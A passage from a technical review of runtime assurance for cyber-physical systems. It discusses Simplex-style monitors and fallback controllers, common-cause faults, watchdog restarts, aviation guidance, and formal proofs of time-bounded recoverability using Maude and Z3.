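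The usual reply is that the fallback has a much smaller job. It only has to stop, land or turn back, not recognise a good route or a smooth ride. This argument works well for the car, but less well where even the safe manoeuvre depends on perception. Braking for a pedestrian, for example, requires detecting the pedestrian.

Cofer's demonstration handles perception with several simple methods. A neural network steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centreline from camera images. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means, one using GPS velocity, one using edge detection in images and one using inertial sensors. A selector uses the estimate with the smallest error, and a contingency manager lets the aircraft proceed, slows it or stops it. The team generated both the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.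 To provoke failures, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The network steered badly, and the monitors intervened.

A correct fallback is of little use if the fault that disables the primary controller also disables the fallback. Suppose a handover is needed once every 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails independently in one handover out of 10,000. The system then has an accident once every ten million hours. If one in a hundred of the faults that stop the primary controller also stops the fallback, the system has an accident about once every 100,000 hours, even if the fallback never fails for any other reason. In Cofer's example, low sun that causes errors in the network could also cause errors in the edge detector, but it would not affect GPS.

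Spotorno and colleagues list sensors, sensor data processing, hardware, training data and software tools as sources of such common causes. Separate program modules do not establish independence if they share any of these. Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the fallback its own sensors and computer, but they must still analyse whatever overlap remains. The SOTER theorem does not cover the remaining overlap because its conditions assume a working fallback.

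### A false model of the machine

Reach(*x*, \*, 2*dt*) is computed from a mathematical model. If the model assumes the car brakes at 8 m/s² but the real car brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, every set in the proof is wrong. At 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so a monitor that hands over control 8.25 m before the crossing will let it run onto the crossing.

ModelPlex is a method that checks the model itself during operation. Its monitor compares two successive measurements and checks whether the model permits the change between them. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) give a small example in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. If *x* changes at the rate *x*² + *x* in the model, then *x* grows from 2 and reaches 3 after some time, but it cannot fall from 2 to 1. A monitor that measured such a fall would detect that the real system had departed from the model.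 A computer derives these checks from the model offline, together with a proof that the safety property holds as long as the checks succeed.

Mitsch and Platzer add two theorems about what a fallback can do once a check fails. Both theorems rely on an inductive invariant *J*, a condition that implies the current state is safe and that every step of the verified model preserves.

The first theorem covers bad commands. If the primary controller outputs a command that the verified model does not allow, the monitor can discard it before it reaches the actuators and substitute one from the fallback. The bad command never affects the plant, so *J* continues to hold. This case corresponds to the SOTER argument.

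The second theorem covers a plant that does not behave as modelled. It states that *J* would have been preserved if the fallback had acted from the last state that agreed with the model. But the monitor detects the discrepancy only from its physical effect, when the system has already left that state. As Mitsch and Platzer put it, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". The theorem therefore guarantees recovery in the model but not in the real system, where the fallback can no longer act from the earlier state.

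The model predicts that the car will slow from 10 m/s to 9.2 m/s after a tenth of a second of full braking. On the wet road it slows only to 9.6 m/s. The monitor detects the difference at once, but this is too late if braking began at 6.30 m. No check could have revealed the problem while the car was cruising, because its motion did not depend on the brakes.

The more useful reply is to put the uncertainty into the model beforehand. Mitsch and Platzer do this for actuators whose real effect may differ from the command by up to a known amount, and prove that *J* still holds while the monitor's checks succeed. They treat uncertain measurements similarly. For the car, a designer might assume braking between 4 and 8 m/s². *R* then consists of the states with at least *v*²/8 metres left, and the monitor has to act 6.25 m earlier at top speed. The model can still be wrong if the road is icy, but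 the checks now warn when conditions fall outside a wider range.

### A late monitor or a failed computer

The crashes in the drone experiment belong to a larger class of faults that arise when the primary controller, monitor and fallback share one computer and operating system, as they do in many designs. If the operating system freezes, all three stop. Running the monitor and fallback on a second computer solves this problem but requires extra hardware.

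Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, describe a way to use only one computer by restarting it and choosing every command so that the machine can survive a restart. In each control cycle, the primary controller computes a command, the monitor decides whether to accept it, and the fallback computes its own command. A small trusted task then checks that the monitor and the fallback both finished in this cycle. If they did, the task sends the selected command to the actuators and resets a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer when it runs out. If either missed its deadline, the task lets the watchdog run out, and the computer restarts and loads a fresh copy of all its software from read-only memory. During the restart, the actuators hold the last command they received.

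This places a stronger requirement on the fallback. Let *τ*c be the length of a cycle, *τ*r the time for a restart, and *I* a set of states. From every state in *I*, the fallback must have a command that, if held constant,

- brings the system to a state in *I* after *τ*c, in case everything works;
- brings it to a state in *I* after *τ*c + *τ*r, in case a restart follows;
- keeps it in the safe set *S* throughout.

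The monitor accepts the primary controller's command only if it passes the same three tests. On the researchers' board, a cycle lasted 50 milliseconds and a restart took at most 250 milliseconds, down from several seconds before they rewrote the start-up software. A car holding 10 m/s therefore covers 3 m during one cycle and a restart. The monitor could let the car hold that speed only if at least 9.25 m remained, compared with 6.75 m if it had to allow for one cycle but no restart.

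Jagtap and colleagues tested seven kinds of fault on a simulated inverted pendulum and a laboratory model helicopter. The ordinary monitor and fallback handled three of them, including a primary controller that stopped responding and one that commanded maximum voltage. The other four affected the operating system or the whole computer, including a frozen operating system and a forced reboot. For these, the watchdog restarted the computer and the machine it controlled stayed safe. According to their comparison, a conventional Simplex design on a single board would not have tolerated any of the four. A late fallback of the kind that crashed the drones would also trigger a restart under this scheme, and the three tests would already have allowed for it.

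The guarantee assumes that the hardware is reliable and that the system runs for at least *τ*r after each restart without another such fault. Otherwise, it could restart repeatedly without ever issuing a new command. Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that a fault can stop the trusted components from producing output but cannot make their output wrong. If corrupted memory changed the monitor's decision without delaying it, the watchdog would not detect the fault. Some machines become unsafe faster than the computer can restart, so the set *I* is empty for them. The designer must then find a faster computer, relax the safety requirement or add the second board.

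### What the argument does not provide

The theorem guarantees only that the system stays in *R*. A primary controller that always steers towards the nearest wall satisfies every condition. The monitor will stop it each time, the fallback will bring the drone back, and the drone will never reach its destination. Liveness ensures that the primary controller regains control, but not that it then steers the drone towards its destination.

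The theorem also does not limit the number of unnecessary handovers. Because the monitor allows for the worst possible command, it often overrides a primary controller that was about to act safely. A car whose primary controller would have braked at 7 m/s² from 7.5 m would have stopped in time, but the monitor takes over at 8.25 m. Desai and colleagues describe the choice of *dt* and *Q* as a compromise and leave it to the programmer. A longer period makes the monitor intervene further from danger and leaves the slower fallback in charge for longer. A short period and a large *Q* let the primary controller drive more of the time but make chatter more likely.

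Leaving the primary controller unverified does not necessarily reduce the total amount of proof. Engineers must instead prove that the fallback works from every state where it may take over, that the monitor computes reachable states correctly, that the model covers the real machine and that the software meets its deadlines. This exchange is clearly worthwhile when the primary controller is a large neural network, because nobody can produce a proof for one that size, but it may not be for a conventional controller of moderate size. Combining modules can add more work. If one module's fallback is safe only when another module has also switched to its fallback, the monitors have to coordinate, and Desai and colleagues leave this problem open.

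### Guidance for civil aircraft

ASTM's standard F3269 and NASA's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) set out what aviation authorities might expect of runtime assurance. The 2017 edition of F3269 covered unmanned aircraft, and the November 2021 edition, F3269-21, covers aircraft systems in general. The NASA document gives preliminary recommendations intended to inform regulators and standards bodies. In 2024, Slagel and colleagues cited both as the available guidance.

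Brat and Pai's recommendations closely match the premises of the argument. The fallback must be "correct and safe from any viable system state" at the moment the monitor detects a violation, which is the requirement that every handover take place within *R*. It must also cover all foreseeable operating conditions and be available as reliably as the danger warrants. Conditions that make the primary function fail must not also disable the fallback or the monitor. The monitor should be as independent of the primary function as possible, confirm that its inputs are valid, and detect a coming violation early enough for the fallback to act. Developers must check that the conditions they assumed in design match those in which the aircraft flies. Brat and Pai accept more false alarms when the danger is more serious.

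F3269-21 has similar provisions. Developers must build the trusted components to the assurance level set by the system's safety analysis. The fallback's output must be ready when the monitor selects it, exactly one source may control the output at any time, and the design must deal with delays and instability during a switch. The standard is more specific about the architecture than NASA's document, and it recommends particular techniques, whereas Brat and Pai leave that choice to the applicant and the regulator.

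F3269-21 supports using runtime assurance with functions that have not gone through the traditional development process for certified software. But Brat and Pai state that the primary function must still meet its usual assurance obligations, because safety must be demonstrated for the whole system and the primary function and runtime assurance may interact in unforeseen ways. They add that the ASTM standard itself warns against using the method "as a substitute for poor complex function design".

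NASA's position is consistent with the theorem. If all the conditions hold, the primary controller's quality does not affect safety. In practice, each condition holds only with some probability, and a worse primary controller makes the system depend on them more often. In the SOTER simulation, every crash followed a handover, so the drone would probably have crashed about half as often with a primary controller that needed half as many handovers.

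## Recovery to a lower level of risk within a deadline

SOTER's liveness condition sets no time limit, so a fallback that takes an hour to return the machine to normal operation satisfies it, even if the machine is close to danger the whole time. Nigam and Talcott set a deadline, counted in ticks of the monitor. They also replace SOTER's two nested sets with a scale of risk levels, which separates the states that require the fallback from those that must never occur.

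### Levels of risk

Nigam and Talcott's specification consists of a finite list of safety properties (levels), an order that ranks them by risk, and a rule that assigns each state exactly one level. One level, bad, is riskier than all the others. Their examples use four levels: safer, safe, unsafe and bad.

The level *safe* covers only some of the states in the safe set, which also includes the states at *safer* and *unsafe*. Nigam and Talcott describe *bad* as a situation, such as an imminent crash, in which other mechanisms like emergency brakes take over, so a system at *bad* need not have had an accident yet. The primary controller runs while the system is at *safer*, so this level serves as the trigger set. When the monitor finds the system at *safe*, it hands over to the fallback.

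Runtime assurance needs more than two levels of risk. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving, gives the distance that a car must keep from the car ahead in case that car brakes hard. A car either keeps this distance or does not. If keeping it counted as "safer" and failing to keep it counted as "bad", the primary controller could never be allowed to leave "safer". Engineers would then have to trust the primary controller and would gain nothing from runtime assurance.

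Nigam and Talcott therefore calculate the required distance for reaction times of one, two and three sampling periods. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the car behind can accelerate at 2 m/s² while it reacts, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. The three distances are about 3.8, 7.6 and 11.4 m. The car behind is at level "safer" beyond 11.4 m, "safe" between 7.6 and 11.4 m, "unsafe" between 3.8 and 7.6 m, and "bad" below 3.8 m. At "safer", it can misjudge the risk in two successive cycles without breaking the rule. At "safe" it can do so once, and at "unsafe" it has to be right every time.

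### The definition

Let *t* be a positive whole number of ticks. A system is recoverable for (safe, safer, *t*) if every run that starts at safe or a less risky level meets two conditions:

- The system is never at bad, either at a check or between checks.
- Whenever the system is at safe at tick *i*, it is at safer, or a level less risky still, at tick *i* + *t*.

The first condition covers the time between checks because the monitor detects nothing then. A drone at 10 m/s flies a metre in a tenth of a second, so it could clip the corner of a thin wall and be past it by the next check.

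### Passing through unsafe

The definition does not restrict visits to unsafe, so a system may spend most of its recovery there. The scalar system with growth factor 1.48 shows why this is useful. As before, the fallback can push inward by up to 0.3 per tick, and a clamp limits the primary controller to 0.1. Safer extends to a deviation of 0.1, safe to 0.25 and unsafe to 0.6, with bad beyond that. Bad begins just short of 0.625, the point from which the fallback can no longer recover. The monitor's decisions take effect one tick late, and the primary controller always pushes outward as hard as it can.

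| Tick | Deviation | Level | Controller acting until the next tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | safe | primary |
| 1 | 0.467 | unsafe | fallback |
| 2 | 0.391 | unsafe | fallback |
| 3 | 0.279 | unsafe | fallback |
| 4 | 0.113 | safe | fallback |
| 5 | 0 | safer | fallback |
| 6 | 0 | safer | primary |
| 7 | 0.100 | safer | primary |
| 8 | 0.248 | safe | primary |
| 9 | 0.467 | unsafe | fallback |

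The monitor detects the problem at tick 0, but the primary controller's last command moves the system into the unsafe level before the fallback can act. The fallback then returns it to the safer level by tick 5. To keep the deviation below 0.25 throughout, the monitor would have to intervene at a deviation of about 0.001, and the primary controller would hardly ever be in control. Allowing the system to enter the unsafe level temporarily gives the fallback time to bring it back.

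### Choosing the deadline

Nigam and Talcott set a deadline because the chance of an accident grows the longer a machine stays at a raised level of risk, even if that level is acceptable. But a shorter deadline requires a stricter fallback, and the machine may be physically unable to recover in time.

Their pedestrian crossing example shows such a limit. They measure risk by the car's spare time, which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, divided by the car's speed. In one version, the car counts as safe from 2 seconds of spare time and safer from 3. With a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, their software proved that the fallback always recovers in five ticks and found a case where four are not enough.

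The difference comes from the brakes. A car travelling at 10 m/s with 2 seconds to spare has 20 m to spare. Full braking preserves that distance and no controller can increase it, so the spare time grows only as the car slows down. After four ticks of full braking, the car is travelling at 6.8 m/s and has 2.9 seconds to spare. After five, it is travelling at 6 m/s and has 3.3 seconds. No fallback could meet a four-tick deadline with these brakes.

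In other cases, a more forceful fallback is enough to meet the deadline. When the lead car in Nigam and Talcott's car-following example could brake at up to 5 m/s², a cautious fallback missed deadlines of two, three and four ticks, but a fallback that always braked as hard as possible met the two-tick deadline.

However, an aggressive fallback may not keep the system safe for long. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has left its lane. Aggressive steering brings the car back quickly, but it may overshoot and leave the lane again. Cautious steering takes longer to bring it back but then keeps it in the lane for longer. A designer who considers only the deadline would choose the aggressive controller.

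### The gap between handover and return

If safe and safer share a border, the system can cross it repeatedly, which is the chatter described earlier. Suppose the border is at 3 seconds of spare time and a car travelling at 10 m/s has just dropped below it. One tick of full braking raises the spare time to about 3.25 seconds, so the monitor returns control to the primary controller. If the primary controller then accelerates fully, the car is below 3 seconds again two ticks later.

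Nigam and Talcott's definition allows the recovery target to be several levels above safe. A designer could insert a level between 3 and 5 seconds in which the current controller stays in charge. The fallback takes over below 3 seconds and brakes for five ticks, until the car is travelling at 6 m/s with 5 seconds to spare. Even at full acceleration, the primary controller then needs more than eight ticks to bring the car back below 3 seconds.

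This makes recovery slower. When Nigam and Talcott raised the threshold for "safer" from 3 to 5 seconds in the crossing example, the fallback no longer met the five-tick deadline. Starting from 10 m/s with 2 seconds to spare, the car would have to slow to 4 m/s, which takes eight ticks.

The latched designs and stricter return tests described earlier instead build the delay into the monitor's rule for returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases the waiting time on how long the system needs to settle under the fallback. The return test in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* makes another early handover unlikely but not impossible, because ruling it out might keep the fallback in control for longer than desired.

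### Exactly *t* ticks or within *t* ticks

In the run in the table, the system fails the definition for a deadline of five ticks, although every recovery ends within five ticks and the deviation never exceeds 0.467. The system is at safe at tick 0 and back at safer at tick 5, as required. But it is also at safe at tick 4, so the definition requires it to be at safer at tick 9. By then the primary controller has resumed and pushed the system out again, to unsafe. No other value of *t* would help, because the run repeats every eight ticks and no single delay puts the system at safer after each of its two visits to safe.

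A run can also satisfy the definition when it should not. Suppose a system alternates between safe at even ticks and safer at odd ticks. Five ticks after any even tick, the system is in the safer state, so the run meets a deadline of five ticks. It fails a deadline of four because the system is then back in the safe state. Chatter at every tick, the fastest possible, therefore satisfies the definition only when *t* is odd.

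Nigam and Talcott probably intended a weaker condition. In their explanation, the system must reach safer "within t logical ticks", and the primary controller then resumes. Their main proof likewise divides each run into recovery periods that end when the system first reaches safer. Under this reading, the run in the table passes with *t* = 5. The alternating run also passes for any deadline, so chatter has to be ruled out separately.

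The same distinction arises in work on recurrence, the property that a system may leave a set but must return to it within a time *T*. For example, a drone may need to see a beacon at regular intervals to keep track of its position. In *Filtering for Liveness*, van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026) base their test on the states from which the system, under a backup controller, is in the set at exactly time *T*. They note that a test for arrival within *T* would be more general. They also prove that if the set is forward invariant under the backup controller, every state in the set passes the exact-time test for any *T*.

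This suggests a way to keep Nigam and Talcott's exact wording. If safer is forward invariant under the fallback, a system that reaches it early will still be there at tick *t*, as long as the monitor waits until *t* ticks after the last visit to safe before returning control. In the table that visit is at tick 4, so the fallback would stay in control until tick 9 instead of tick 6.

### Recovery and durability in temporal logic

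A system that recovers and immediately relapses has gained little. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore require two things after a violation: recovery within a time *α*, which they call recoverability, and no further violation for a time *β*, which they call durability. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time:

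*R*(*φ*) = ¬*φ* U[0, *α*] G[0, *β*) *φ*.

Here *φ* is any property that should hold, such as "the car is in its lane". The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". The formula requires *φ* to be false until some moment no later than *α*, and then to be true for at least *β*. If *φ* is true at the start, it has to stay true for *β*.

The word "until" means that the first recovery must last. Suppose a system is below safer at ticks 0 and 1, at safer at tick 2, below it again at tick 3 and at safer from tick 4 on. With *α* = 5 and *β* = 2, the system fails the formula because its first recovery lasts only one tick. It would pass a weaker test, usually called stability, which accepts any lasting recovery that starts in time.

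Chen and colleagues also score each run with two numbers, *α* minus the recovery time and the time the property then holds minus *β*. Let *φ* mean "the system is at safer", and again let *α* be 5 ticks and *β* be 2. In the run from the table, the system recovers at tick 5 and stays at safer for three ticks. Its score is therefore (0, 1), which means it recovers with no time to spare and stays at safer one tick longer than required. It also meets both bounds when measured from any other tick below safer. This run therefore satisfies Chen and colleagues' requirement at every violation, but fails Nigam and Talcott's definition for every *t*.

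By contrast, the alternating run meets Nigam and Talcott's second condition with *t* = 5, but its recoveries last only one tick, so it fails Chen and colleagues' formula for any *β* above 1. That formula also has no counterpart to "bad". A car that hits a pedestrian and returns to "safer" four ticks later satisfies it, so a designer who uses the formula must forbid "bad" separately.

To cover a whole run, Chen and colleagues put "always" in front of *R*(*φ*) and describe the result as a requirement on every recovery. Taken literally, the formula is stricter, because it also applies at the last tick before a new violation. If *β* is above 1, *φ* cannot hold for another *β* from that tick, so any relapse breaks the requirement, however long *φ* had held before. Requiring *R*(*φ*) only when *φ* is false avoids this.

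The position of "always" also matters. Chen and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that had to stay at least 1.5 m away from buildings but came too close several times during an unsteady climb. They set both *α* and *β* to 4 seconds. With "always" outside the formula, the worst episode was one in which the drone took 4.25 seconds to recover, slightly too long, and then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds. With "always" inside the formula, the drone counted as recovered only once it never came too close again, which took 77.3 seconds.

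Under runtime assurance, durability depends partly on the primary controller. To guarantee it, the monitor must either keep the fallback in charge for longer or return control only when the system is so far inside the safer region that no command can take it out within *β*.

### Disruptions and the difficulty of automatic proof

Recovery is harder to prove when a system has to respond to disruptions with new plans. In *Time-Bounded Resilience*, Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024) use the example of a researcher travelling to a conference while flights are delayed or cancelled and events move. The researcher has *a* + *b* units of time to reach the goal. An adversary can cause up to *n* disruptions, all within the first *a* units, which leaves at least *b* units to recover. A plan is resilient if it reaches the goal in time and, after any possible disruption, there is a new plan that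 is resilient against the remaining *n* − 1 disruptions.

With no disruptions, the question is whether there is a plan that reaches the goal in time. Finding one may be hard, but checking a proposed plan is quick. Problems of this kind form the class NP, the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. With one disruption, the question is whether there is a plan such that, for every disruption, there is a new plan that works. Each further disruption adds another "for every" and another "there is". The level in the hierarchy corresponds to the number of these alternating phrases, so *n* disruptions lead to level 2*n* + 1.

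Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for that level, meaning it belongs to the level and is as hard as any problem in it. They prove hardness by translating a two-player game into a planning problem. One player sets variables to make a logical formula true, the other sets variables to make it false, and the disruptions represent the second player's moves. The result covers systems that can take only a limited number of actions per time step and whose safety violations are easy to recognise. In earlier work, the group showed that a version without time limits is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains the whole hierarchy. They also showed that without restrictions on the system the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case.

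An automatic prover is unlikely to be fast on every such problem, and each additional disruption can make the task much harder. A good plan is no longer enough, because the proof must also include a response to every disruption, then to every disruption of those responses, and so on. In one set of tests with two events to attend and a day to spare, Ban Kirigin and colleagues' program confirmed resilience against one flight disruption in 81 milliseconds and against two in 147 milliseconds. With three, it took about 7.5 seconds to find that the schedule was not resilient. These are small problems, but the theorem concerns the worst case and does not rule out quick proofs for particular systems.

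Nigam and Talcott's problem avoids these alternations because the designer chooses the fallback in advance. The prover does not have to find a new plan for each disturbance. It only has to search for a run that starts at safe and either reaches bad or is not at safer after *t* ticks. If no such run exists, the system is recoverable. The search is still hard because speeds and distances vary continuously, which leaves infinitely many runs to rule out.

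## Proving recoverability before deployment

Test drives cannot establish time-bounded recoverability, because there are infinitely many possible runs, each of unlimited length, and entering a bad state even briefly between two checks counts as a failure. Nigam and Talcott reduce this to a problem that a computer can attempt. They use conditions on the sampling period to account for the time between checks, induction to reduce runs of any length to runs of *t* ticks, and symbols to represent all the starting values at once.

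### Conditions on the sampling period

If a system changes level and changes back between two checks, the monitor misses both changes. Nigam and Talcott define three conditions that limit what the monitor can miss. Each must hold for every tick that the scenario's speeds and accelerations allow.

- **One-transition adequacy:** the level changes at most once during a tick.
- **Adjacent-level adequacy** (≺₁-adequacy in their notation): if a tick starts and ends at different levels, the system is at one of those two levels throughout. If it starts and ends at the same level, the system may visit less risky levels in between, but the only riskier level it may visit is the next one.
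- **Bad-adequacy:** if neither the start nor the end of a tick is at bad or at the level just above bad, the system is not at bad in between.

A hypothetical drone flies past a thin mast in a straight line at 10 m/s. Its state is "bad" less than 0.3 m from the mast, "unsafe" from 0.3 to 0.5 m, "safe" from 0.5 to 0.65 m, and "safer" beyond that. The monitor checks the state every 0.1 s, and two consecutive checks happen to fall half a metre before and half a metre after the drone's closest point to the mast.

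| Closest distance | Distance at both checks | Level at both checks | Riskiest level in between | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 m | 0.74 m | safer | safe | one-transition |
| 0.45 m | 0.67 m | safer | unsafe | one-transition, adjacent-level |
| 0.20 m | 0.54 m | safe | bad | all three |

One-transition adequacy implies adjacent-level adequacy, which implies bad-adequacy. To see the second implication, take a tick that starts and ends at safe or safer. If the two levels differ, adjacent-level adequacy keeps the system at one of them. If they are the same, the system gets at most one level riskier, so it reaches unsafe at worst. The converses fail, and the first two rows of the table show passes that break a stronger condition but not a weaker one.

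No sampling period, however short, gives the drone one-transition adequacy, because its path can dip just inside the 0.65 m border and leave again between two of the monitor's checks. A period of 0.08 seconds does give it bad-adequacy. The drone covers 0.8 m in that time, so if it is at least 0.5 m from the mast at two consecutive checks, its closest distance between them is at least √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 m, which is just outside the bad region.

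Safety filters must also account for the time between checks, because the plant holds each command until the next one arrives. Suppose the barrier constraint from the car example, *v*(1 + *a*/8) ≤ *k*·*m*, has *k* = 20 per second instead of 1. At 10 m/s with a margin of 0.5 m, the car may hold its speed, and a tenth of a second later the margin is −0.5 m. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, calculate a bound on how much such a quantity can change within a period and include it in the constraint. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) describes a filter that recalculates a similar margin at each check, so that its guarantee covers the whole period, provided that the filter's optimisation problem has a solution. Both methods adapt the constraint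 to the sampling period, whereas Nigam and Talcott fix the levels and test whether the period is short enough for them.

### Ticks that skip the level safe

Even with checks every 0.08 seconds, the drone flying towards the mast can be 1.2 m away at one check and 0.4 m away at the next. It has then gone from "safer" to "unsafe" without any check finding it at "safe", the level that triggers the handover. Nigam and Talcott therefore add a no-skip condition, which forbids any tick from starting at a level less risky than "safe" and ending at one riskier than "safe".

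Bad-adequacy does not imply this condition, as the drone example shows. Adjacent-level adequacy does imply it if the system must pass through safe to get from safer to unsafe, because a tick that went from safer to unsafe would then include a third level. A designer who can prove only bad-adequacy has to check for skipping separately.

When a car approaches the crossing at constant speed, its spare time falls by 0.1 seconds between checks. If the safe range were only 2 to 2.05 seconds, a car with 2.06 seconds to spare would skip that range and be unsafe at the next check. With a range of 2 to 3 seconds, a car at constant speed stays in the safe range for about ten checks.

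### From one recovery to unbounded runs

A system is one-period recoverable for (*safe*, *safer*, *t*) if every run of *t* ticks that starts in a *safe* state ends in a *safer* state and is never in a *bad* state, at or between checks. With *t* = 5 and a period of 0.1 seconds, such a run lasts half a second.

Nigam and Talcott's main theorem connects this property to time-bounded recoverability. If the sampling period satisfies any one of the three adequacy conditions and no tick skips safe, then a system is recoverable for (safe, safer, *t*) if and only if it is one-period recoverable. One direction is immediate, because the first *t* ticks of an unbounded run from safe form a run of the required kind.

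The proof of the other direction divides any run that starts at *safe* or a less risky level into normal periods and recovery periods, and uses induction on the number of periods. A normal period lasts until a check finds the system at *safe*. A recovery period starts at that check and lasts until a later check finds the system at *safer*, when the next normal period starts.

During a normal period, the system is at a level less risky than safe at every check, and the last tick of the period ends at safe. Both ends of every tick are therefore at least two levels above bad, so adequacy rules out reaching bad in between. Since no tick skips safe, the system cannot reach a riskier level without starting a recovery period. One-period recoverability then guarantees that the system avoids bad and reaches safer within *t* ticks. A new normal period begins, and the same argument applies.

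The unsafe level has another use here. If the scale had only bad, safe and safer, safe would be the level just above bad. Bad-adequacy would then not cover a tick from safer to safe, and the system could enter a bad state during that tick.

The induction also requires the one-period proof to cover every state from which a later recovery might begin. For example, a proof that covers only cars starting at 2 m/s or more does not cover a second recovery that begins after the fallback has slowed the car to 1 m/s.

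### A test stricter than the definition

A run of *t* ticks contains infinitely many instants, but adequacy makes it possible to check the run using only the states at the ticks. Under one-transition adequacy, the system can be at bad during a tick only if it is at bad at the start or the end. Under adjacent-level adequacy, it can also enter and leave bad within a tick that starts and ends at unsafe. Under bad-adequacy, it can do so within any tick that starts or ends at unsafe.

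Nigam and Talcott use one test that is sufficient in all three cases. The system must not be at bad, or at the level just above it, at any check during the recovery. With four levels, the level just above bad is unsafe, so the test is stricter than the definition of recoverability, which allows a system to pass through unsafe while recovering. The scalar system from the previous section would fail the test at tick 1.

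A failed test does not show that the system can reach a bad state. To let the fallback pass through unsafe states, a designer could insert another level between unsafe and bad, since the fallback only has to avoid the level next to bad to pass the test. But the new level must be wide enough for the sampling period to remain bad-adequate, which takes up some of the room between safe and bad.

### Searching for a counterexample

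The remaining task is to search runs of at most *t* ticks from infinitely many starting states. Nigam and Talcott automate this search with rewriting modulo SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), a technique that Rocha, Meseguer and Muñoz introduced for systems with infinitely many states in *Rewriting modulo SMT and open system analysis* (2016). An SMT solver takes a list of constraints and looks for values that satisfy all of them.

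The search uses symbolic states. Instead of a car at 7 m/s, the program works with a car at speed *v*, together with constraints such as 2 ≤ *v* ≤ 10. One symbolic state represents every concrete state that satisfies its constraints. The engineer describes the system in Maude, a language in which rules replace one state with the next, and each cycle takes two steps. In the first, the car reads its sensors, updates its knowledge and chooses an action. In the second, time advances by *dt*. Maude creates new symbols *y*′ and *v*′ for the car's position and speed and adds the constraints

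*v*′ = *v* + *a*·*dt*  and  *y*′ = *y* + ½(*v* + *v*′)·*dt*.

The solver Z3 then determines whether any values satisfy all the constraints collected so far. To test bad-adequacy for a pair of levels, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Maude takes a symbolic state and adds the constraint that it is at the first level.
2. Maude advances this state by one tick, and Z3 checks whether the result can be at the second level. If it cannot, no tick connects the two levels and the pair passes.
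3. Otherwise, Maude advances a copy of the starting state by a shorter time *dt*₀, which is itself a symbol with a value between 0 and *dt*.
4. Z3 looks for values that put the start at the first level, the end at the second level and the state at *dt*₀ at bad. Any such values describe a counterexample. If there are none, the pair passes.

With four levels, there are ten pairs to check. The searches for the other properties work the same way, and the search for one-period recoverability applies the stricter test at every tick.

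Failing to find a counterexample counts as a proof because the search is complete. Lee and Bae (2025) explain in *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* that every concrete run from a state that the symbolic state represents has a matching symbolic run. A search through all the symbolic runs therefore cannot miss a concrete one. Simulation can miss runs, no matter how many starting states the engineer tries.

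For the crossing example, a short argument by hand confirms that a 0.1-second tick is bad-adequate. Suppose bad means less than 1 second of spare time and unsafe means 1 to 2 seconds. If the car brakes or holds its speed, its spare time falls by at most 0.1 seconds in a tick. If it accelerates, its spare time falls throughout the tick, so it is lowest at the second check. So a car with at least 2 seconds to spare at both checks has at least 1.9 seconds in between.

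### Results for the sampling period

Nigam and Talcott tested a sampling period of 0.1 seconds in ten scenarios and stopped any test that took longer than an hour. The three numbers after each scenario are the thresholds for "safer", "safe" and "unsafe", as multiples of the speed. In the versions "with bounds", the car also counts as "safer" if it is slow enough or far enough from the crossing. The last three scenarios use the distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and differ in how hard the lead car may brake.

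| Scenario | Bad-adequacy | Adjacent-level adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing 3, 2, 1 | proved (130 s) | timeout |
| Crossing 3, 2, 1 with bounds | proved (172 s) | refuted (358 s) |
| Crossing 5, 2, 1 | proved (89 s) | proved (149 s) |
| Crossing 5, 2, 1 with bounds | proved (78 s) | refuted (172 s) |
| Following 3, 2, 1 | timeout | proved (1,413 s) |
| Following 6, 4, 2 | proved (51 s) | refuted (52 s) |
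| Following 7, 5, 1 | proved (55 s) | proved (83 s) |
| Following, lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | timeout | timeout |
| Following, lead car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | timeout | timeout |
| Following, lead car brakes at up to 2 m/s² | proved (304 s) | proved (533 s) |

They did not test one-transition adequacy, whose definition alternates "for all" and "there is" too often for automatic proof to be practical.

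Both crossing scenarios with bounds failed on ticks from safe to safer. The rule for slow cars probably caused this, since the 5, 2, 1 version without bounds passed. For example, if "slow" means below 2 m/s, a car at 2.03 m/s might have exactly 2 seconds to spare and brake at 0.5 m/s². After 0.04 seconds its spare time is 1.98 seconds, so it counts as unsafe. By the next check it has slowed to 1.98 m/s and counts as safer. This does no harm, and bad-adequacy is enough for the theorem.

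A timeout is not evidence for or against a property. In the first car-following scenario, the test for bad-adequacy timed out, but the property holds because it follows from the stronger adjacent-level condition, which the program proved. A timeout also does not show that the problem is inherently hard. When Nigam and Talcott raised the highest crossing threshold from 3 to 5, a test that had run for an hour without an answer finished in two and a half minutes. They consider the speedup plausible because the levels became coarser, but they cannot say exactly what caused it, since Z3 relies on several heuristics.

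A timeout leaves a gap in the overall proof. When the lead car could brake at 5 m/s², the most forceful fallback passed the recovery test for two ticks, but the program had not established either form of adequacy for that scenario. The result therefore covers only the checks in a single recovery. It does not rule out entering a bad state between those checks, and it does not extend to longer runs.

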